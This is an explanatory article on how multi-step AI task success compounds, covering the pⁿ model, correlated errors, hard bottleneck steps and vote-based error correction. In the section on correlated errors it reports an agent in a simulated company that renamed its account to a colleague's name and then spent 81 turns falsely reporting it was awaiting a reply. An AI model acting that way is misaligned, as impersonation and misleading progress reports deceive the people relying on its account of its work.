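# Correlated Errors, Uneven Steps and Bottlenecks in Multi-Step AI Tasks

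## What does the independent-step model assume, and what does it predict?

Many tasks that people give AI systems are chains of smaller steps. An agent (a language model that can run commands and use software tools) that repairs a faulty program has to find the right file, work out the cause of the fault, change the code and run the tests. Even a plain written answer is a chain, because a language model produces text one *token* (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. To estimate how often the whole chain comes out right, researchers usually start with the independent-step model, which raises the chance of getting one step right to the power of the number of steps.

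A *step* is one unit of work that someone can judge right or wrong. Its size is a matter of choice: a token, a line of a proof, a command, a day's work. *Step accuracy*, written p, is the share of all attempts at a step that are right. If every step has the same accuracy, if the steps have no influence on one another, and if a task of n steps succeeds only when all n are right, then

success = p × p × … × p = pⁿ.

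Engineers have long used the same product, known as Lusser's law, for a machine that fails if any one of its parts fails.

A long task can fail often even when each step is highly accurate. Under this model, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time when p = 0.99 and 90% of the time when p = 0.999.

| Step accuracy | Success at 10 steps | Success at 100 steps | Success at 1,000 steps | Length at 50% success |
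|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 | 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The last column comes from running the calculation backwards. Fix a success rate s and ask at what length the system falls to it. Setting pⁿ = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), and so

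n = ln(s) / ln(p),

a formula that Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive in the same way. When the error rate e = 1 − p is small, ln(p) is very nearly −e, and the length at 50% success is roughly 0.69/e. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, gives the resulting figures for text: about 70 tokens at an error rate of 1%, about 700 at 0.1%. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes the feasible task ten times as long.

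### Hazard rate and half-life

In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail, the *hazard rate* is the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far. In the independent-step model, it is 1 − p at every step. A constant hazard rate produces exponential decay, meaning that the same fraction of the remaining runs fails over each further stretch of equal length. Radioactive atoms decay in the same pattern, which is why the task length at 50% success is also called the half-life.

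The model can measure task length by the time a human would take instead of the number of steps. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Forethought, 2025) does this, fitting an exponential curve to AI agents' results on software tasks. The hazard rate is then the chance of failure per minute of human work, and the half-life becomes a *time horizon*, the task length at which a system succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. This version avoids having to decide where one step stops and the next begins. A system is as likely to complete a 60-minute task as to complete six 10-minute tasks in a row.

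Under exponential decay, a run that has gone well for an hour is as likely to fail in the next minute as a run that has just begun. This also explains why a system with a time horizon of one day can't manage two days' work simply by doing a day's work twice. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so a system with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

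The task length a system can handle falls sharply as the required success rate rises. The length at 80% success is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the length at 50% success. At 90% success the fraction is about a seventh, and at 99% about a seventieth. A system with a time horizon of an hour at 50% would have one of under a minute at 99%. These ratios depend only on the shape of the curve, so they hold for any system with a constant hazard rate, whatever that rate is, but not in general for other systems.

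### One formula, two opposite arguments

Much of the formula's fame comes from an argument that language models of the usual kind have no future. The argument's best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, a machine-learning researcher at New York University and, at the time, at Meta. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) drew a tree of all possible token sequences containing a smaller tree of correct answers. He let e be the probability that any one token leads out of the smaller tree, and wrote the probability that an n-token answer is correct as (1 − e)ⁿ. Since this goes to zero as n grows, he called the models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He repeated the slide at Harvard the next year (LeCun 2024, *Objective-Driven AI*).

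LeCun acknowledged that the argument assumes errors are independent, which he called "a very strong assumption" in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He also considered training the system on good answers to the questions people ask. He estimated that this might cover 80% of them, but said the remaining questions are so varied that no training set could cover them all.

Sinha and colleagues solve the same equation for task length. Near perfect accuracy, the length at 50% success is about 0.69/(1 − p), and the extra length from a fixed gain in p grows with the square of 1/(1 − p). Raising p from 0.98 to 0.99 adds about 35 steps, and raising it from 0.99 to 0.995, half the gain, adds about 69. If the length at 50% success doubles from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16, step accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.71, 0.84, 0.92 and 0.96. Someone who tracked only step accuracy would see progress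 slowing, even though the length kept doubling. Sinha and colleagues therefore conclude that tests made of short questions can give a false impression of slowing progress. They present the equation as an illustration and do not expect real systems to follow it.

The two arguments are mathematically compatible. LeCun holds the error rate fixed and lets the task get longer, while Sinha and colleagues hold the success rate fixed and let the error rate fall. They disagree about how far and how fast the error rate can fall, which is an empirical question that can't be settled with the formula.

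A long correct output does not refute the formula either. A system that writes a correct 10,000-token proof half the time could have an error rate of about 0.007% per token and fit the formula exactly. Because the error rate is adjustable, the model can match any single success rate, so it can only be tested by comparing success rates at several lengths. If a system succeeds half the time at 100 steps, the model predicts that it will succeed 71% of the time at 50 steps and 25% of the time at 200.

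### The four assumptions

Four separate assumptions stand behind pⁿ, and each can fail while the others hold.

1. The task needs every step. One wrong step anywhere spoils the result. This is a fair description of a long addition, less so of a search in which a wrong turn costs time and nothing else. In text, as Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, point out, most slips are minor (an odd synonym, a grammatical stumble) and have no effect on what comes after. LeCun's version sidesteps the difficulty by definition, because his e counts only the tokens that leave the set of correct answers.

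2. All steps are equally hard. If they are not, but the other three assumptions hold, success is still a product, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. The number of steps then no longer determines it, since two tasks of the same length can contain very different steps.

3. The steps are independent. Whether one step is right has no bearing on whether another is. An agent that misreads its instructions at the start violates this at once, because a single misunderstanding will spoil many later steps. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) treats the power formula as what one would naively get from errors that are both independent and identically distributed, and reports that it fits the measured accuracies badly. A poor fit of that kind counts against the second and third assumptions taken together and does not settle which of them is at fault.

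4. There is no repair. Once a step has gone wrong, nothing later can save the task.

The quickest objection to LeCun was to his assumption that errors are never repaired. In the discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one commenter replied that models which reason in writing before they answer can put down a wrong result, then find and correct it. The probability of error then rises and falls within one answer, whereas LeCun's argument assumes that errors only accumulate. Another commenter defended a weaker form of his worry, that a model can learn to correct only the kinds of mistakes people correct in public. Forum posts are full of small grammatical errors followed by sound sentences, but scientific papers seldom show the blunders removed in drafting. It seems to me hard to dispute that models sometimes repair their errors, but the first comment doesn't show that they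 do so often enough to matter.

Miranda proposes replacing the formula pⁿ with a process that has two states, on track and off track, and some chance at each step of getting back on track. If the chance of going off track is 1% per step and the chance of returning is 10%, the process is on track 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01) = 91% of the time in the long run. The probability of being on track is already very close to 91% after 100 steps, where pⁿ would give 37%, and it is still there after 1,000 steps. So even a modest chance of recovery stops the decline, provided that only the final state counts and no error does permanent damage.

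### Step accuracy and the survival factor

Dropping independence does not mean giving up multiplication. The chain rule of probability holds for any events whatever:

P(all n steps right) = P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right, given step 1 right) × … × P(step n right, given all earlier steps right).

A step's *survival factor* is the probability that it is right, given that every earlier step was right. For the first step, this is its accuracy. If success means getting every step right, the probability of success is the product of the survival factors, no matter how much the steps differ or how their errors depend on one another. The hazard rate at a step is one minus its survival factor.

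Step accuracy is a different quantity. Sinha and colleagues define it as the share of runs in which a given step is right regardless of whether the state before it was right. To measure step accuracy at step 50, one scores that step in every run. To measure the survival factor, one scores it only in the runs that have made no mistake in the first 49, which at 0.99 per step would be about 61% of them. Under independence the two numbers agree. Otherwise they can differ a good deal, as a task of two steps, each with an accuracy of 0.9, already makes plain:

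| How the errors fall | Step accuracy, both steps | Survival factor of step 2 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.9 | 0.90 | 81% |
| Always in the same runs | 0.9 | 1.00 | 90% |
| Never in the same run | 0.9 | 0.89 | 80% |

The independent-step model therefore goes wrong by using one average step accuracy in place of all the survival factors, not by multiplying. Someone who measures a step accuracy of 0.99 and predicts 37% success at 100 steps may observe 60% instead. The measurement and the arithmetic are both correct in such a case, but the geometric mean of the survival factors is 0.995 (the hundredth root of 0.6), so the average over all attempts was the wrong number to raise to a power.

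The chain rule can also be used to guarantee a minimum success rate. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system that checks each intermediate result, keeps the first one that passes and retries after a rejection. It assumes that whenever all steps so far are correct, the system has at least some minimum chance of getting the next one right, and it raises that minimum to the power of the number of steps. In the paper's hypothetical example, the system has 100 steps and up to 12 tries at each. The check rejects half of all tries, and at most 2 in 10,000 accepted results are wrong. The minimum per step is then about 0.9996, which guarantees a success rate above 95.6%. This calculation has the same form as pⁿ, but it doesn't require independent steps because it uses a lower bound on every survival factor. Runs that make an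 error and later repair it would add to the guaranteed rate.

### The length curve and the scale curve

The formula gives two different curves, which people often confuse when arguing about long tasks. The *length curve* plots one AI model's success against the length of the task. Since p is fixed and n varies, it decays exponentially. The *scale curve* plots success on a fixed task against the model's size or capability, so p varies while n is fixed.

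The scale curve has a different shape. On a 100-step task, raising step accuracy from 0.9 to 0.95 raises success from 0.003% to 0.6%, a change too small to see on most charts. Raising accuracy to 0.99 brings success to 37%, and 0.999 brings it to 90%. In terms of time horizons, a system succeeds 6% of the time on a task four times as long as its 50% horizon. If the horizon then doubles four times, success on that task rises to 25%, 50%, 71% and finally 84%.

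In the independent-step model, a single number, p, determines both curves, so measuring one is enough to calculate the other. This no longer holds if the model's assumptions fail. A departure from the assumptions *flattens* a curve if it makes the curve change more gradually than the model predicts, and *sharpens* it if it makes the curve change more abruptly. The same departure need not have the same effect on both curves.

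Three departures from the model matter most. Errors can cluster within a run, when a shared cause such as a misread instruction makes many steps more likely to fail. A few hard steps, or bottlenecks, can be so much more likely to fail than the others that they largely decide the outcome. Difficulty can also change during a run, so that the hazard rate is different late in the run than at the start.

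## Do correlated errors raise or lower the chance of finishing a long task?

Errors are *positively correlated* if runs that get one step wrong tend to get other steps wrong too, as happens after a misread instruction. If a task needs every step to be right, and each step's accuracy stays the same, positive correlation raises the chance of success. One mistake is enough to fail a run, so when the same number of mistakes is concentrated in fewer runs, more runs have none.

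*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example in which one toss of a fair coin decides both steps of an agent's two-step task. Both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so the independent-step model predicts a success rate of 1/4 for the task, but the true rate is 1/2.

Real runs can cluster errors just as heavily. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Those 81 wasted turns caused only one failed task, whereas 81 errors spread across separate runs could have ruined up to 81 tasks.

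### The two-step formula

Let p₁ and p₂ be the accuracies of two steps, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between their outcomes, which is 0 for independent steps and 1 for steps that always succeed or fail together. Then

P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The second term is the whole effect of dependence, and it has the same sign as ρ. For two steps that are each 90% accurate, the chance that both succeed is 0.81 + 0.09ρ. Since ρ can range only from about −0.11 to 1, correlation can raise that chance by up to 0.09 but lower it by at most 0.01.

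The range of possible success rates widens as the number of steps grows. For a task with 100 steps, each 99% accurate, the success rate is 99% if all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs, and zero if every run contains exactly one error, at a random step. The independent-step model gives 37%, but the step accuracies alone don't determine which extreme the true rate is closer to.

### Longer tasks

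For more than two steps, "positive correlation" needs a more careful definition. Suppose three steps all go wrong in 28% of runs, and exactly one goes wrong in the other 72%, with each step equally likely to be the wrong one. Every step is then right 48% of the time. Any two steps are both right in 24% of runs, slightly more than the 23% that independence would give, so every pair is positively correlated. Yet no run gets all three right, while independence would give 11%.

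*A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application* (Esary, Proschan and Walkup, 1966) gives a condition that rules out such cases. The condition concerns scores that never go down when a wrong step becomes right, such as the number of right steps, or whether the last ten steps are all right. Steps are *associated* if no two such scores have a negative covariance, meaning that no two tend to move in opposite directions from run to run. Independent steps are associated. So are steps that depend on a shared condition and on their own separate luck, as long as the shared condition affects them all in the same direction.

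The result follows in two moves. Take as one score whether step 1 is right, and as the other whether steps 2 to n are all right. Because their covariance is not negative,

P(all n right) ≥ p₁ × P(steps 2 to n all right).

Repeating the argument for the remaining steps gives P(all n right) ≥ p₁p₂…pₙ. In reliability engineering, a task that needs every step is a *series system*, and its success rate is at least the product of the step accuracies whenever the steps are associated. The journal paper, *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967), extends the theory beyond variables that take finitely many values.

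This settles the direction of the effect but not its size. Lin and colleagues bound the size by comparing two products. True success, R, is the product of the survival factors q₁q₂…qₙ, while the usual prediction is the product of the step accuracies p₁p₂…pₙ. Exchanging one factor at a time splits the difference into one term per step, and so

|R − p₁p₂…pₙ| ≤ |q₂ − p₂| + |q₃ − p₃| + … + |qₙ − pₙ|.

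Write Rₖ₋₁ for the chance that the first k − 1 steps are all right, and ρₖ for the correlation between getting step k right and having made no mistake before it. Each gap is then

qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ × √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) × √((1 − Rₖ₋₁)/Rₖ₋₁).

The last factor grows as clean runs become rare, so late in a long task even a modest correlation makes the survival factor differ from the step accuracy. The same growth eventually pushes the bound above 1, where it is useless because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. In an example from Lin and colleagues with 20 steps and survival factors of 0.9, a constant correlation of about 0.13 is enough to do this.

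The theorem assumes that nothing repairs a failed step. Under that assumption, if none of the ρₖ is negative, the product of the step accuracies never overestimates the chance of success. So if an agent does much worse than its step accuracies predict, something other than positively correlated errors must be the cause. Lin and colleagues measured positive correlations in a simulated household environment, and success there did exceed the product.

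### A mixture of good and bad runs

Suppose half of all runs start well and have a step accuracy of 0.999, while the other half start with a misunderstanding that lowers it to 0.98. Within each kind of run, steps fail independently. The average step accuracy is 0.9895.

| Steps | Good runs | Bad runs | All runs | Predicted from the average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 82% | 90.4% | 90.0% |
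| 100 | 90% | 13% | 52% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 37% | practically 0 | 18% | 0.003% |

The two right-hand columns differ because of *Jensen's inequality*. For a function whose graph bends upwards, the average of the function's values is at least as large as its value at the average. The function pⁿ bends upwards in p, and more sharply the larger n is. At 100 steps, a run with the average accuracy would succeed 35% of the time. Raising the accuracy of half the runs to 0.999 increases their success rate by 56 percentage points, while lowering the accuracy of the other half by the same amount reduces theirs by only 22 points. By 1,000 steps the bad runs have all failed, so the overall success rate is half that of the good runs. After that, it declines at the same rate as the good runs' success rate, about a tenth of the rate for a run with the average accuracy.

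The correlation that produces these effects is only about 0.009 between any two steps of the mixture, which would be very hard to detect by comparing pairs of steps. But its effect adds up over the 4,950 pairs in a 100-step run, or the roughly half a million in a 1,000-step run. Lin and colleagues' bound allows a difference of up to 40 percentage points at 100 steps, where the actual difference is 17. At 1,000 steps the bound is far above 100 points, so it doesn't rule out any difference.

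This kind of clustering makes success decline more gradually as tasks get longer. In the mixture, success falls to 80% at 23 steps and to 50% at 111, so the 80% length is 0.21 times the 50% length, compared with 0.32 in the independent-step model. The difference is greatest for the longest tasks. Success in the mixture falls to 10% only at about 1,600 steps, whereas independent steps with the same average accuracy would reach 10% at 218.

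The scale curve also flattens if progress cuts error rates by the same proportion in good and bad runs. On the 1,000-step task, cutting all error rates tenfold raises the success rate from 18% to 52%. For a system with the same average accuracy but independent errors, the success rate would rise from 0.003% to 35%.

The pooled hazard rate falls during the task, from 1.05% at the first step to 0.34% after 100 steps and 0.11% after 300, because the bad runs fail early and good runs make up a growing share of those left. No single run becomes safer as it goes on. Differences between tasks can also make the hazard appear to fall. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves which analysts had taken as evidence of a falling hazard could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, at different rates.

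Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, tested 19 models on chains of requests to simulated web services. The models passed 74% of the 20-subtask chains, excluding those that no model passed. Multiplying the success rates on the separate subtasks predicted 41%, so the gap was in the expected direction. One explanation is that runs that do well on one subtask tend to do well on the others. Another is that the grading checks only the final answer and the earlier results it depends on. Passing runs needed a median of 14 calls for 20 nominal subtasks, so the task may not have required every step.

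### The claim that correlation speeds up the decline

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, reach the opposite conclusion. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks and argued that success falls faster than the independent-step model predicts because "a confused agent tends to stay confused". An appendix offers a derivation. Let each of T steps fail with probability ε, and let the covariance between any two failures be ρε² (this ρ is a rescaled covariance, not the correlation used above). The number of failed steps then has variance

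Tε(1 − ε) + T(T − 1)ρε².

So far this is correct. The appendix goes on to infer that

P(all steps right) ≤ exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2),

which would be a decline faster than exponential.

The shared coin is a counterexample to this bound. It has T = 2 and ε = 1/2, and both steps fail together half the time. The covariance is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, so ρ = 1. The bound is then exp(−1.25), or 0.29, but the true success rate is 0.5. The mixture is also a counterexample, since at 100 steps the bound is 22% and the true rate is 52%.

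The derivation fails where it passes from the variance to the bound. Positive covariance leaves the average number of failures at εT and spreads the runs more widely around it. A wider spread can mean more runs with many failures and also more runs with none. The appendix invokes the inclusion–exclusion principle, which in this case reads

P(all right) = 1 − (sum of the single failure probabilities) + (sum of the probabilities that both steps of a pair fail) − …

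Positive covariance adds ρε² to each of the T(T − 1)/2 pair terms, which have a plus sign in the expansion. The correction is therefore the size given in the appendix but has the opposite sign. For two steps the expansion ends there, and the coin example gives 1 − 1 + 1/2 = 1/2. For longer tasks, groups of three or more steps also matter, so the general proof needs association, a stronger condition than positive covariance between pairs.

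In its discussion, *Beyond pass@1* also makes a stronger claim, that the probability of failure is at least of the order of ε × exp(ρT). This cannot hold for long enough tasks, because for any fixed positive ρ the bound grows without limit as the task gets longer, and a probability cannot exceed 1.

The measurements are mixed. Khanal and colleagues assume that a long task has about four times as many steps as a short one. One model, Qwen3 30B, solved 75.8% of the short tasks, so the independent-step model predicts that it would solve 0.758⁴ = 33% of the long ones. It solved 22%. But eight of the ten models did better than predicted on long tasks. On medium tasks, which have twice as many steps as short ones, six of the ten did worse than predicted, some by very little. The step multiples are also rough, and if long tasks had 5.4 times as many steps as short ones, Qwen3 30B's shortfall would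 disappear.

### What can push success below the prediction

Negatively correlated errors can lower the chance of finishing. If the coin makes the first step right only on heads and the second only on tails, each step is right half the time, but the agent never succeeds. *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications* (Joag-Dev and Proschan, 1983) gives the general result. Steps are *negatively associated* if a score that rises with one group of steps never has a positive covariance with a score that rises with a non-overlapping group. The inequality for series systems then reverses, and the chance of success is at most p₁p₂…pₙ.

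One of their examples, sampling without replacement, has a counterpart in testing. Suppose a test designer puts exactly one trap at a random place in every 100-step task, and the agent falls into every trap but makes no other mistakes. Its step accuracy is 99% and its success rate is zero. But strong negative correlation across many steps is impossible. If all pairs among n steps have the same correlation, it cannot be lower than −1/(n − 1), or about −0.01 for 100 steps. When the expected number of errors per task is well below one, negative correlation can lower the success rate only slightly. For 10 steps at 99% accuracy, the worst arrangement gives a success rate of 90.0%, compared with 90.4% for independent errors.

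A more likely reason for a shortfall is that step accuracy falls as the task gets longer. Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, found that models make substantially more errors when a single prompt combines several tasks, even tasks they solve reliably one at a time. The models used fewer tokens on each task, as if they were dividing up a limited budget. In four experiments, Zhao asked two open reasoning models for twice as many steps. Accuracy on the first steps, which the short and long versions shared, was lower in the long version every time. Accuracy measured on short tasks is then too high for long ones, and multiplying it across steps overestimates the chance of success whether or not the errors are correlated.

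### When correlated errors do harm

The benefit of clustering depends on comparing systems with the same step accuracy. It is just as reasonable to consider a case where a first mistake makes later ones more likely and so raises the average error rate. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps until its first mistake and on 5% of steps afterwards. If a single mistake ruins the task, the agent's success rate at 100 steps is 37%, the same as if its error rate had stayed at 1%, because later mistakes can't change the outcome. But its average step accuracy falls from 99% to 97.5%, and raising that average to the power of 100 would wrongly predict a success rate of 8%.

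The aftereffect starts to lower the chance of success once the task allows a mistake. If the same agent may make one error in 100 steps and still succeed, it succeeds 46% of the time, compared with 74% without the aftereffect. Clustered errors are still better than independent errors at an average accuracy of 97.5%, which would give a success rate of only 29%.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after an error. It interprets the fall as a rising hazard rate. But the average includes runs that had already gone wrong, so mistakes caused by earlier mistakes could explain the whole decline even if the hazard rate stayed constant.

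Correlation can also hurt when errors can be repaired, because an error then does lasting damage only if the checker misses it. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps, a checker misjudges 10% of steps, and the agent corrects every error the checker catches. If their mistakes are independent, the checker misses one in ten of the agent's errors, and the chance of completing a 100-step task is 90%. If they share the same misunderstanding, so that the checker is wrong wherever the agent is, the checker catches no errors and the chance falls to 37%.

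Agents often fail to act on evidence that could prompt a repair. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of these runs, evidence of the error appeared in the record before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it can't be used to estimate how often agents repair their mistakes.

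Correlation also harms a *redundant system*, which fails only if enough of its parts fail together. Esary and colleagues prove that if the parts are associated, the chance that all of them fail is at least the product of their separate failure probabilities. Suppose two parts each work 90% of the time. If they fail independently, at least one works 99% of the time. If they always fail together, at least one works only 90% of the time, the same as with a single part.

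The same effect applies to repeated attempts at one task. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) uses Jensen's inequality to show that a hidden condition shared by all attempts raises the chance that every attempt succeeds and lowers the chance that at least one does. In the 100-step mixture, if the misunderstanding comes from the wording of the task and so affects either all of five attempts or none, all five succeed 30% of the time, compared with 4% for independent attempts with the same success rate. At least one succeeds 75% of the time, compared with 97% for independent attempts.

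## Do a few hard steps account for most failures?

In some tasks, a few hard steps account for most failures, but the average step accuracy doesn't show this. Suppose 99 steps of a 100-step task each have an accuracy of 0.9999 and the remaining step has an accuracy of 0.0099. The average is 0.99, for which the independent-step model predicts a success rate of 37%. The actual rate is 1%, because almost every run fails at the hard step.

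### Spread within a task

When steps fail independently, a task's success rate is the product of their accuracies. For a given average accuracy, this product is largest when all steps are equally accurate, so differences between steps can only lower the success rate. Small differences barely lower it. If half of 100 steps have an accuracy of 0.999 and half have 0.981, the success rate is 36.5%, compared with 36.6% if every step has 0.99. As long as every step's error rate is small, the success rate depends almost entirely on the expected number of errors per run, which is one in both cases.

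The loss becomes serious when a single step takes up most of the expected errors. The average accuracy is 0.99 in every row of this table:

| Accuracy of the hardest step | Accuracy of the other 99 | Success | Failed runs in which the hardest step goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 37% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.995 | 30% | 72% |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 9% | 99% |
| 0.0099 | 0.9999 | 1% | practically all |

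In the second row, a single step out of the hundred goes wrong in 72% of the failed runs, yet the success rate is only seven percentage points below the prediction. So a hard step can account for most failures without clearly affecting the overall success rate. If a task needs every step, it can't succeed more often than its hardest step does, however the errors depend on one another. This limit also affects the scale curve.

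Spread between tasks has the opposite effect, for the same reason that a mixture of good and bad runs succeeds more often than its average accuracy would predict. The same collection of steps can show both effects. Suppose there are 100 tasks of 100 steps each. Of the 10,000 steps, 100 are hard, with an accuracy of 0.0099, and the rest have an accuracy of 0.9999. If each task contains one hard step, every task succeeds 1% of the time. If one task contains all 100 hard steps, the other 99 tasks succeed 99% of the time and the average success rate is 98%. If instead every step has an independent 1% chance of being hard, the average is exactly the 37% that the independent-step model predicts. Calculating even the average success rate therefore requires knowing which steps belong to the same task, as well as how accurate each step is.

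### Longer tasks

The length curve now depends on how the number of hard steps grows with task length. Suppose hard steps have an accuracy of 0.9, easy steps never fail, and a 100-step task contains ten hard steps.

| Growth in the number of hard steps | Success at 100 steps | Success at 1,000 steps | Success at 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
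| With the square root of length | 35% | 4% | 0.003% |
| With the logarithm of length (10, 15, 20) | 35% | 21% | 12% |
| None (always ten) | 35% | 35% | 35% |

If easy steps never fail, only proportional growth produces exponential decay. Any constant error rate above zero on the easy steps eventually makes the decay exponential in the other cases too. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would multiply each figure in the last column by about 0.37.

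### A million steps by voting

When no step is especially hard, repeating each step and taking a vote can make a very long task reliable, as Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A system that got 1 in 1,000 moves wrong and couldn't repair its errors would have practically no chance of finishing.

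Their system, MAKER, calls a language model separately for every move. Each call includes the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, but no other history. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that does not involve it. The model replies with a move and the resulting position, and the system passes both to the next call. Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering, because they estimated that it would complete the task more cheaply than the other commercial models they compared.

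For each move, MAKER collects answers until one of them has k more votes than any other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

The formula comes from an old gambling problem. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image, with right and wrong swapped, that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, because it has k more right votes than wrong ones. Voting therefore raises the odds of being right to the power k. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 999 to 1. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the odds to about a million to one, so the chance of getting a million moves all right is only 35%. Requiring a lead of three raises the odds to about a billion to one, and that chance to 99.9%.

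The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, n, and the total cost of the calls grows in proportion to n × ln(n). If each call had to give several moves at once, the expected cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call, because two votes count as the same only if every move in them matches.

MAKER solved the puzzle without an error, using a lead of three. The theory behind it is still the independent-step model, with the accuracy of a vote in place of the accuracy of one answer. Meyerson and colleagues assumed that all steps have the same error rate, and they checked this in several ways. The error rate stayed about the same as they added disks. They also ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on a random sample of 10,000 steps and found no step that went wrong both times. This is good evidence against a large group of hard steps but weak evidence against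 very rare ones, because if only one step in a million were hard, the sample would have about a 1% chance of including it.

The full run did show signs of unevenness. If all steps had the same error rate and failed independently, the first two votes would both be wrong on no more than one or two steps. With a loose limit on answer length, Meyerson and colleagues counted many more such steps. Accuracy was around 90% for answers longer than about 700 tokens and roughly 99.9% for shorter ones. MAKER therefore discards any answer that exceeds 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and draws a new one. This hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which both votes were wrong.

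Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. In the published samples of wrong answers, the model mistook the bottom disk on one peg for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto that peg. The illegal move was the same in each sample, but disk 13 was written at opposite ends of the list, so the samples counted as two different answers and split the votes for the wrong move. The right answer won, and its lead kept growing with extra samples. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a single step with an abnormally high error rate could be enough to make a long task fail. They suggest rewording the prompt between votes so that the same phrasing doesn't produce the same mistake every time.

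### Steps that voting cannot fix

A different puzzle, Checkers Jumping, does contain such steps. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) compares it with the Towers of Hanoi. The puzzle starts with n red pieces and n blue pieces at opposite ends of a row, with one empty cell between them, and the aim is to swap the two groups. A piece can move into the empty cell by sliding forward or by jumping over one piece of the other colour. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so even the largest puzzle they tried needs only 323. Pushkin and Abbé gave the models the winning strategy and, as in MAKER, made a separate call for each move.

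To find the hard steps, they put the model in the correct position at each step and sampled its answer 25 or 50 times. Since every sample starts from a correct position, this measures the survival factor directly. In the Towers of Hanoi, the error rate of OpenAI's o4-mini stayed at or below 0.08 on every step, up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, most steps had an error rate near zero, but a few exceeded 0.5 for o4-mini from size 12 onwards and for GPT-5.2 at size 15.

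Voting has opposite effects on these two kinds of steps:

| Accuracy of one answer | Accuracy with a lead of 3 | Accuracy with a lead of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.9% | practically 100% |
| 0.6 | 77% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 2% |

With k = 3, voting raises the odds of a correct answer from 9:1 to 729:1 when p = 0.9. When p = 0.4, it lowers them from 2:3 to 8:27, and a larger k lowers them further. Because the task needs every step, one step at p = 0.4 limits the whole task's success rate to 23%, however reliable the other steps are.

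The threshold of 0.5 applies when the wrong votes agree. If they scatter over many answers, the right answer can win with well under half the votes. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a proposal for voting on the small steps of business tasks, assumes that errors are independent from call to call, that each call is wrong less than half the time, and that wrong answers rarely coincide. The hard steps of Checkers Jumping break the last two conditions, because the model is wrong on them at least half the time and tends to repeat the same wrong answer.

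*Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) had already found a similar split on multiple-choice tests. With more votes per question, GPT-3.5 did better on easy questions and worse on hard ones, and its total score often rose at first and then fell. For example, if a model has 90% accuracy on half of the questions and 40% on the other half, one answer per question gives a score of 65%, a majority vote of three gives 66%, and a very large number of votes gives 50%. In a chain of steps, getting a hard step wrong fails the whole task instead of losing a single mark.

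Pushkin and Abbé's results, from 50 runs at each size, show how much this matters. The last column gives results for their method, LEAD, which makes the model plan several moves ahead when its answers disagree.

| Model | Size n | Moves | One answer per move | Voting, lead of 3 | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
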